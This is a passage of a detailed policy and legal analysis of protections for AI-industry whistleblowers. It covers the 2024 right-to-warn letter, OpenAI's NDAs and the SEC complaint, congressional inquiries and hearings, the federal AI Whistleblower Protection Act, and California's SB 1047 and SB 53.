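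Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every frontier developer. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. All three were computer scientists well known for their research and for warning about advanced AI.

The signatories asked companies to make commitments but did not propose a statute. Lessig, however, who represented 15 former OpenAI employees about a week after the letter appeared, told Gazetteer SF that his clients might seek their freedom to speak through "legislation, or litigation".

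### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories reached their demands through five premises:

1. AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are.
2. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, so nobody can count on all of them to share it voluntarily.
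3. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be the one failing to deal with the problem.
5. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and no law yet regulates many of the risks.

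Sonia Katyal had made much the same point about inside information in 2018, when writing about discrimination. Hilton gave an example closer to the signatories' worries. OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling the dangers of new models, and he thought it thorough. But if commercial pressure left the responsible team too little time to do the work properly, the public would have no good way to find out, because team members could complain only to the company.

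The signatories also doubted that a company's own governance could solve the problem. OpenAI was an obvious test, because a nonprofit board controlled it. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Most employees threatened to quit, he returned within five days, and most of the board then left.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, gave an account that, if true, makes the board look even less useful to employees. He said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's weak defenses against espionage. He also said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him he would have got only a warning if he had not sent the memo. The company's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Only Aschenbrenner's side is public in any detail, but more than a week after he gave his account, Zvi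 Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI.

The two legal premises were broadly right, apart from exceptions such as the SEC's rule on NDAs and New York's wider whistleblower law. But if companies cannot be trusted to volunteer information, it seems odd to ask them to volunteer protections for the people who might reveal it. A partial answer is that employees can check this kind of promise themselves, because they see the contracts they are asked to sign. Public pressure had also just worked on OpenAI within a week. But an employee fired in breach of a public promise might have little basis to sue, whereas a statute would give her a claim.

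### The four principles

The letter asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit", wording that seems broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization with relevant expertise.
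3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those same recipients and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they keep the freedom to go to the public.

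If the San Francisco engineer's company had adopted these principles, she could have sent her findings to a federal agency as long as she protected trade secrets, and the company would have broken its commitment by firing her for doing so. If the company had no adequate anonymous process, or she had used one and it had failed, she could also have given the confidential test results to a newspaper. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

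The principles covered far more warnings than most whistleblower laws do. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. The definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity for that harm. It would cover a general warning about AI escaping human control, which the federal test of a substantial and specific danger probably would not.

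### How the companies replied

OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also told the outlet that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. AIWI dates the hotline to April 2024 and the committee to late May, both before the letter. Neither provided the process the signatories wanted, which would also reach regulators and an independent organization.

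In response, Ziegler told CNN that it was hard for outsiders to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments on safety testing, given the commercial pressure to move quickly. A Google spokesman declined to comment to the *New York Times*. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, speaking for herself about the letter, said her company had an anonymous hotline for reports that it was not complying with its own safety policy.

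### The lack of specific accusations

Casey Newton of Platformer complained that the signatories had revealed very little. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, published the same day as the letter, Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Newton found only one specific complaint from him there, which concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to it before testing the model properly, which the company denied. Newton also wanted the signatories to connect their fears to actual products and decisions, and to explain what safe development would look like.

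Newton acknowledged that the signatories' confidentiality agreements were one possible explanation. Kokotajlo had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, but he was still bound by the obligations he accepted when he joined. He said on the *Hard Fork* podcast that they made it "tricky" to go into detail. Barnes thought confidentiality mattered more than the clauses Vox had exposed, because it covers any criticism based on what an employee saw at work. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism is based on public information. By this reasoning, OpenAI's concessions in May did not remove the larger obstacle to speaking out.

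This defense is hard for outsiders to test, since someone with nothing to reveal could offer it too. Kokotajlo weakened it on the same podcast by saying that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI. If so, he could have made much of his case from public sources. The thin evidence is a fair reason to doubt that OpenAI was reckless, but it is a weaker objection to the principles, because people can want a way to raise warnings before they have seen any danger. Nanda supported the principles on roughly that basis. Newton himself agreed in the end that employees of AI companies should be able to talk openly about what they see.

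### Trade secrets and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected publicly to the principle on confidential information. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought this principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgment, and that some disclosures could be "outright dangerous". He would have accepted a narrower demand for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

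Saunders defined trade secrets and intellectual property as information that another organization could use to copy a system, weakening the company's competitive position. Confidential information is a much wider category, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An employee could therefore reveal that managers had cut a test short without helping a rival build the model.

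This distinction answers the commercial objection better than the safety objection. A description of how to get a model to plan a cyberattack might be very useful to an attacker even if it were useless to a competitor. The drafting also leaves a gap, because the principle on open criticism expressly protects trade secrets, but under the principle on confidential information, people need only avoid releasing it "unnecessarily". In an extreme case, an employee could argue that she had to reveal a trade secret to make her warning credible.

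Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He argued that AI developers had let their staff talk freely in public about catastrophe on the understanding that nobody would leak. If safety researchers reserved the right to disclose what they learned, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Askell replied that her colleagues at Anthropic included her in discussions of launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can tolerate internal objections, but not how colleagues would treat someone who might take an objection to the press.

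Saunders and Ziegler defended the fallback as an incentive. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, they wanted companies to build a reporting process that people would use, and expected that OpenAI at least would not do so unless failure had consequences. A company that disliked leaks could reduce them by creating a process employees trusted. Mowshowitz found this reasonable but thought the principle on confidential information went too far. He would have adopted the other three principles and relied on employees to break confidentiality only in an emergency and accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise an alarm.

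In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's NDAs, and US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. Voluntary change continued, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. But as Lawfare pointed out in a passage that AIWI quotes, the promises OpenAI made in May had not changed the law, so any frontier developer could still propose restrictions as broad as OpenAI's. Legislators would later have to decide whether a law should protect reports to the public at all.

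## The case for a federal statute

In June 2024, nearly a year before Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his bill, "one or more" anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers turned to existing law and complained to the SEC about the agreements that the company made its staff sign. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, also co-founded and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. On July 1 he sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on July 13, using a copy from Grassley's office.

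### The complaint to the SEC

The complaint itself is confidential. But a press release from Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four violations that he alleged in the letter:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
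- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

Kohn relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule against obstructing reports, which also binds private companies. Dodd-Frank allows anonymous reports, but an employee who must ask for consent can't make one. If she must also keep the agreement secret, she can't show the SEC the clause that breaks the rule. And without the chance of an award, she has less reason to risk her career.

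The SEC had punished other companies for similar terms. In its first such case, in 2015, it penalized the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that required employees to get permission before discussing certain matters. It did so even though KBR had written the statement before Dodd-Frank passed and had agreed to correct it. This precedent mattered to Kohn because OpenAI had already begun to change its agreements. He asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their rights.

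Outsiders can't easily judge the complaint, because the agreements Kohn sent with it are confidential too. Press summaries also made it sound stronger than it was. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), Kohn said that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about securities violations. In his own list, he alleged only a missing exception and a consent requirement. The difference may not matter much legally, since the rule covers any action that impedes a report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

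Even a complete victory would have protected only reports about securities law. Kohn tried to close this gap with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed federal agencies to use existing law against AI's harms, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Whistleblower Network News, the firm's fact sheet also cited the 2016 trade-secret immunity and a criminal provision in Sarbanes-Oxley. Both concern violations of law, so neither would help the engineer in San Francisco.

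### Congress questions OpenAI

Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters in less than three weeks. Four Democrats and an independent signed the first, dated July 22 (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Four of its twelve questions were about how OpenAI treated employees who raised concerns. The senators asked OpenAI to promise not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements or shut critics out of tender offers. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and reporting channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether it followed those practices itself.

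Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on July 31. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. He also described an anonymous "Integrity Line", which he dated to March 2024, a month earlier than AIWI does. The senators had asked whether former employees could sell their vested equity in tender offers. Kwon did not answer that question and instead repeated that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity.

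Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on August 1, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's and requested records. He asked for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers could have shown how the consent requirement worked in practice, and any refusals would have been damaging. An absence of refusals would have been hard to interpret, however, because employees might not ask a company for permission to report it.

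OpenAI's public answer was broader than its earlier statement. A spokesperson said the company's policy protected employees' rights to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). That policy, if OpenAI followed it, would protect an employee in the engineer's position better than most laws did. But by August 2 OpenAI had not provided the records Grassley's staff wanted, though his formal deadline was still two weeks away.

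Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed up on these assurances in a letter of August 8 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Kwon had told the senators that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to government agencies. Warren and Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract.

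Company policy may not protect an employee whose contract contradicts it. For example, a handbook might allow her to contact any agency while her contract requires the company's consent. A lawyer might tell her that she would probably win a dispute, but she would still be risking her job if she went ahead. A statute can remove that uncertainty by overriding the contract.

Warren and Trahan also observed that OpenAI's employees appeared to have aired their safety concerns publicly only after the company released a product. Their main example was GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests into a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. Warren and Trahan said they wanted the answers so they could decide whether Congress needed to act. Both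 had already introduced whistleblower bills on other subjects.

### The hearing of September 17, 2024

Before the OpenAI affair, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, stressed the importance of AI whistleblower protection at a Senate Judiciary hearing on September 12, 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News. A year later, the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law invited four people with inside experience of large AI developers. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the hearing with Josh Hawley, the senior Republican. The quotations below come from Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) unless another source is named.

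Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the crisis of November 2023. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she asked Congress to give AI employees "clear legal channels" for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law did not cover. She thought this and five other measures, including transparency requirements and independent audits, were worth taking whether or not very powerful AI was close.

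She said that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". One of her examples was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the required approval of a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board. Microsoft had denied this when the accusation surfaced alongside the right-to-warn letter, but according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, it reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny.

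Hawley then read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman described extensive testing, outside reviews and robust monitoring before every release. He asked whether it was accurate. Toner said OpenAI's activities could accurately be described that way, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer shows why a law against misleading investors is not enough. A company may truthfully describe a safety process that is too weak, and its employees would then have no false statement to report.

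In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) asked legislators for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for whistleblowers, so that communication with insiders would be safe and easy. He attached the right-to-warn letter, which he had signed and which had addressed its demands to companies rather than legislators. He also testified that for long periods at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

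Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, echoed the other witnesses' calls for more support for whistleblowing. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* quotes her as saying that when you decide whether to report, it is "you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers could harm you over the smallest mistake. A ban on retaliation would help only partly, because an employee would still need a lawyer to tell her which reports the ban covered.

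David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, argued more broadly against relying on voluntary promises. His opening statement did not ask for whistleblower protection. He said that in 2018 Facebook tried to show people fewer viral videos, and TikTok took advantage. He concluded that when one company acts responsibly, a less responsible one fills the gap, so Congress should write laws with "shalls rather than mays". The argument applies less directly to whistleblowing, because a company that lets its staff talk to regulators loses no users, though it does invite scrutiny that its competitors avoid.

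Blumenthal and Hawley were working on a general framework for AI law at the time. When Blumenthal listed its principles at the hearing, he mentioned licensing, an oversight body, watermarks and legal liability, but not whistleblowers. Legislators who disagreed about all four proposals could still support a separate whistleblower bill.

### What the bill would protect

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. Its five original cosponsors were Republicans Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Schatz, Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House companion. The clauses described below are from the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as introduced.

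The bill protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", which means any lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at or above the state of the art at the time. This definition closely fits the flaws Saunders described in his testimony, which would have let employees steal OpenAI's best model. An employee would not have to show that a theft was likely or that the lapse broke any law. But the definition would not cover a flaw that let outsiders trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, because nobody would have acquired the model.

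The second subject is an "AI violation", which can take either of two forms:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The first form adds little for an employee who knows of no violation, and it leaves out state law. A breach of California's SB 53 would qualify only if it also involved a federal violation or a substantial and specific danger.

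The second form fills the gap that the right-to-warn signatories complained about. Grassley took the test from the law for federal employees and added national security to it. That law lets a civil servant report the danger itself, but under the bill an AI employee has to report a failure to respond to the danger. If an engineer goes to a federal agency on the day of the first alarming test result, her employer could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. Her case is much stronger once the employer decides to release the model anyway. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts would have to.

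The bill also doesn't specify who must have failed to respond. So an OpenAI employee might have been able to report Microsoft's release in India, if it had posed a serious enough danger, and claim protection from retaliation by OpenAI.

Luskin wants the definition to include breaches of a company's own safety protocols, and gives the rushed tests of GPT-4o as an example. Without that addition, an employee who sees her company skip a promised test has to show a reasonable belief that a specific danger resulted. This may be impossible if the skipped test would have revealed the danger. Luskin's proposal would solve this problem, but it could also give companies a reason to make fewer safety commitments.

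Under either definition, the bill protects employees who "reasonably believe" that they are reporting a vulnerability or violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. Both Luskin and the National Whistleblower Center describe the standard as good faith, which makes it sound more lenient than it is. The bill would not protect an employee whose belief was sincere but unreasonable.

The bill applies to far more than frontier developers. It gives five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, one of which includes any system that learns from data and improves. A hospital that uses diagnostic software could therefore be covered. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation, but has no rule for classifying a word processor with a powerful chatbot inside it. The exclusion is also part of the definition of an "artificial system".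 One of the five definitions of AI refers only to "a set of techniques", so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to that definition.

### Who may report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. AI companies may hire contractors for sensitive work, including safety tests. Retaliation includes threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment". The post-employment wording could help a former employee whom a company excludes from a tender offer because she reported a danger. It would help less if the company excluded her for refusing to sign an exit agreement, since refusing to sign is not a report.

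An employee can take a report to any of these recipients:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- her supervisor, or someone else at the company whom she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the misconduct

Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to a "Federal" agency, but this bill leaves out that word, so it may also cover reports to state agencies. The bill doesn't cover reports to journalists, the public or an independent safety organization. It also doesn't give employees the clear point of contact that Saunders wanted. The engineer could choose among many agencies, but she would have to work out which one understood AI well enough to act.

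The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which may cause trouble if a whistleblower's evidence contains trade secrets. The bill covers reports of dangers that break no law, but the 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not. Her employer could argue that disclosing trade secrets in such a report was unlawful and therefore unprotected. An express immunity in the bill would have removed this doubt.

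### From the Labor Department to a jury

An employee who suffers retaliation first files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The aviation procedure then applies, including its contributing-factor standard.

If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court, where either side can demand a jury. Many employees in contested cases would probably be able to sue, because the aviation procedure would last 210 days if every step took its full time, not counting the hearing.

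Under the bill, an employee who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay plus interest. The National Whistleblower Center notes that the bill has no punitive damages, but thinks double back pay serves a similar purpose without the heavy burden of proof that punitive damages require.

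Staff at AI companies may lose more in equity than in pay, but the bill doesn't mention equity. A court might award the lost equity as compensatory damages or under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy", but it might not count equity as back pay, which the bill doubles.

### How long an employee would have

Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Secretary of Labor before suing in federal court. The complaint goes through the aviation procedure, which has a deadline of 90 days, and the bill's three-year limit applies only to the lawsuit. The National Whistleblower Center overlooks the earlier deadline when it describes the time limit for a claim as "a minimum of three years" and praises it for giving whistleblowers time to find a new job before they start a public legal fight. An employee who relied on that description could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the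 chance to sue.

| Step | Time limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Secretary of Labor | 90 days after the retaliation | Aviation act, which the bill adopts by reference |
| Earliest move to federal court | 180 days after the complaint, if there is no final decision | The bill |
| Latest move to federal court | 3 years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts, or 6 years after the retaliation, whichever comes first | The bill |
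| Outer limit for a lawsuit | 10 years after the retaliation | The bill |

Suppose the bill were law and the engineer lost her job on March 1, 2027. She would have until May 30 to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she complained on May 1 and received no final decision, she could sue from late October until March 1, 2030. But if she relied on the National Whistleblower Center's account and spent the summer looking for work before filing a complaint, she would miss the May 30 deadline and could lose her claim.

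A court might still excuse a late complaint in unusual circumstances, or decide that Congress cannot have meant to combine a 90-day deadline with such long ones. The second argument is hard to make because the text lists its exceptions to the aviation procedure, and the 90-day deadline is not among them. The deadlines are also compatible, since the longer ones can control how long an employee may wait before moving her case to court.

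The confusion may come from the way Grassley's bill combines older laws. Its limits of three, six and ten years closely match those in Dodd-Frank, which lets an employee go straight to court. In the AI bill, those limits come after a mandatory first complaint with its own deadline. Adding a sentence like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley that allows 180 days for the first complaint would fix much of the problem.

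### The ban on waivers

No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights the bill grants. This includes agreements that require arbitration before an employee can use the bill's procedure. If the bill protected the engineer's report to a federal agency about the danger, her employer could not use an NDA forbidding that report to defend her dismissal.

The National Whistleblower Center suggests that the bill would stop employers from forcing people to sign restrictive NDAs. Under the bill's text, employers couldn't enforce such terms to override the rights it grants, but they would face no penalty for writing them. Kohn had asked the SEC to fine OpenAI and make it notify its staff, but the bill requires neither fines nor notices. An employee who had never heard of the statute might therefore read her NDA and keep quiet.

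The bill would also have left much of OpenAI's original exit agreement alone. It gives departing employees no right to criticize a company in public, so the company could still ask them not to. In remarks published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley said that his legislation was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality".

### The sponsors' case

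Grassley wanted a federal statute mainly because AI whistleblowers had come to him and said that things weren't right. He wanted them to have the same protection as people elsewhere in government and the private sector. He also had to explain why he, a Republican who supports free enterprise, wanted a new rule for business. He said that government is a legitimate "referee" within that system, and that people who see wrongdoing should be able to report it before it does more harm.

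Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, was more concerned with what the government doesn't know. In his office's press release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), he said that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public. He presented the bill as one of several tools for closing that gap. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued in the same release that engineers and researchers are the first to spot dangerous flaws, and that the bill would get national security concerns to regulators in time.

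The release also stated as fact that AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs were deterring reports to the government. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were dropping non-disparagement terms. A release from Grassley's office about a week later referred more carefully to companies' "alleged" use of restrictive agreements. But the case for the bill doesn't depend on non-disparagement terms, because employees still had confidentiality obligations, and a company could still fire them for reporting a danger that broke no law.

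The National Whistleblower Center made the fullest legal case. It described AI as the latest in a series of powerful new industries whose insiders lacked explicit protection until Congress acted. Like the right-to-warn signatories, it stressed that misconduct at AI companies might not be illegal yet. The center also expected protection for internal reports to improve how companies manage risk, because employees could speak to a supervisor before they went to the government. It argued that whistleblowers would matter more if federal and state governments deregulated AI, since officials would have fewer other ways to learn what companies were doing.

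Luskin supports the same argument with Justice Department figures. By her account, whistleblower tips led to about 70 percent of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The figures show that insiders can reveal much that investigators would miss. They are weaker evidence for this bill, because fraud whistleblowers can receive a share of the money and the bill offers no awards.

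Some of these commentators are not fully independent. Kohn represented the OpenAI whistleblowers and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill. Luskin was the press contact for Kohn's law firm when the SEC letter became public, and her analysis of the bill shares several passages with the center's. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but their agreement about the bill, including the good-faith standard, does not come from two independent readings of the text.

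### The coalition and the labor committee

The bill gained wider support on June 10, 2025, when 22 organizations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The signatories, listed by the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, included whistleblower organizations such as the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network, technology groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Knowledge, and the National Employment Law Project. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project also signed, but no AI developer did.

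The groups argued that employees, rather than regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about the risks of the technologies they were building. Many of those warnings concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The groups cited the right-to-warn letter as evidence that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people silent.

The groups wrote to Cassidy because Grassley's committee did not have the bill. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee had held the 2024 hearing. But the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to Cassidy's labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley's office said that Cassidy's committee had jurisdiction but did not explain why.

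The bill probably went to Cassidy's committee because the Senate assigns a bill by its main subject, and nearly all of this bill's operative provisions are employment law. It forbids employers to punish workers for certain reports about AI and sends the workers' complaints to the Secretary of Labor. Its official purpose begins "to prohibit employment discrimination". If Grassley had written a criminal law against silencing AI whistleblowers, it might well have gone to Judiciary, where as chair he could have scheduled a vote on it. Instead, he needed either Cassidy to take up the bill or a way around the committee, which he and Coons tried in 2026.

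## The case for state law: California and the states that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, twice got protection for AI whistleblowers through the California legislature while Congress had yet to vote on any. He had advantages that Grassley lacked. States write much of American employment law, and California's covers the staff of most frontier developers because they work there. Governor Gavin Newsom also accepted that the state might have to act alone. When he vetoed Wiener's first bill in September 2024, he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

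### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Most of it set rules for developers of the largest models, who would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Employees could have reported violations of these rules to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of Wiener's next bill.

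Winshell (2025) described wider protections in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet. He wrote that SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm. An early version of the next bill suggests that he was right about contractors and advisers. Its definition of an employee includes corporate officers, and also contractors and unpaid advisers if they work on assessing or managing risk. Wiener's office had probably copied this definition from SB 1047, because it mentions "covered models" and "critical harm", terms from SB 1047 that the new bill never defines.

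Newsom does not seem to have objected to the whistleblower clauses. In the passages of his veto message that the committee reproduces, he criticized the bill for singling out the most expensive models, ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and lacking a basis in evidence about how AI was developing. But a California governor can veto individual items in a bill only if they are appropriations, so Newsom could not veto the rest of the bill and keep the whistleblower clauses.

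### A whistleblower bill with little opposition

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By March it combined two ideas from SB 1047, a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described SB 53 as a slimmed-down version of the failed bill.

The version of March 27, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. It protected reports on two subjects:

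- activities that posed a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage
- false or misleading statements by the company about how it managed that risk

An employee could report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Contractors were clumsily defined as a firm and its managing officer, plus any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for violating the law. A freelance safety tester might not have fit that definition.

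The advocacy groups Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes their letter of support. Like the right-to-warn signatories, they argued that existing law left AI employees exposed because their industry was "nearly unregulated".

The sponsors also wanted every covered company to have an anonymous internal reporting process, so that employees could raise a problem and the company could fix it without involving the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the sponsors presented the requirement as making an existing industry practice mandatory.

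The Judiciary Committee had received no opposition in time for its hearing on April 8, and the Senate later passed the bill 37 to 0. Protecting AI whistleblowers was evidently not very controversial in Sacramento at that stage, though companies may have seen little reason to fight a small bill so early. The San Francisco Public Press later obtained letters to legislative committees in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower clauses.

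### The governor's experts and the July version

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the experts considered insiders important for "surfacing misconduct" and "identifying systemic risks". They favored protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". By the outlet's account, they also wanted people to be able to report any safety risk before it caused harm. The March version of SB 53 had set a much higher threshold for reporting.

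*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. That fairly describes the bill's transparency rules, which Wiener added after the report came out. But the whistleblower clauses were already in the bill when the final report appeared, and Wiener narrowed them afterward.

The July 8 version of the transparency rules required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The rules also helped whistleblowers, because an employee who could not show a catastrophic risk might still be able to show a violation of the rules.

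Wiener strengthened the whistleblower clauses in July as well. The March version of the bill had forbidden any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a report, but LawAI doubted that this kind of wording would cover an NDA signed by an individual employee. The July version added contracts, which removed the doubt. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence the outside firms that assess their models, but it did not bar them from dropping a firm that made a report. The Assembly committee then proposed that the Attorney General publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

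By mid-July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the larger bill outright, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also reported that the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups would oppose the bill unless Wiener changed it.

### The changes of September 2025

Wiener made most of the important changes to the whistleblower clauses between September 2 and September 5, a few days before the legislature's final votes.

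| | March 27 | July 8 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a catastrophic risk that broke no law | All employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk | Employees and contractors | Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Outside firms that assess models | Possibly, as contractors | Contracts could not silence them | No protection |
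| Deaths or serious injuries needed | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks that counted | Any | Those a model conducted or assisted | Those a model carried out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Additional test | None | None | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety |

The March version of the bill used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk" to define which contractors it would protect. The September version used almost the same words to define which employees it would protect, and no longer covered contractors. LawAI considers this omission a serious gap, because frontier developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior.

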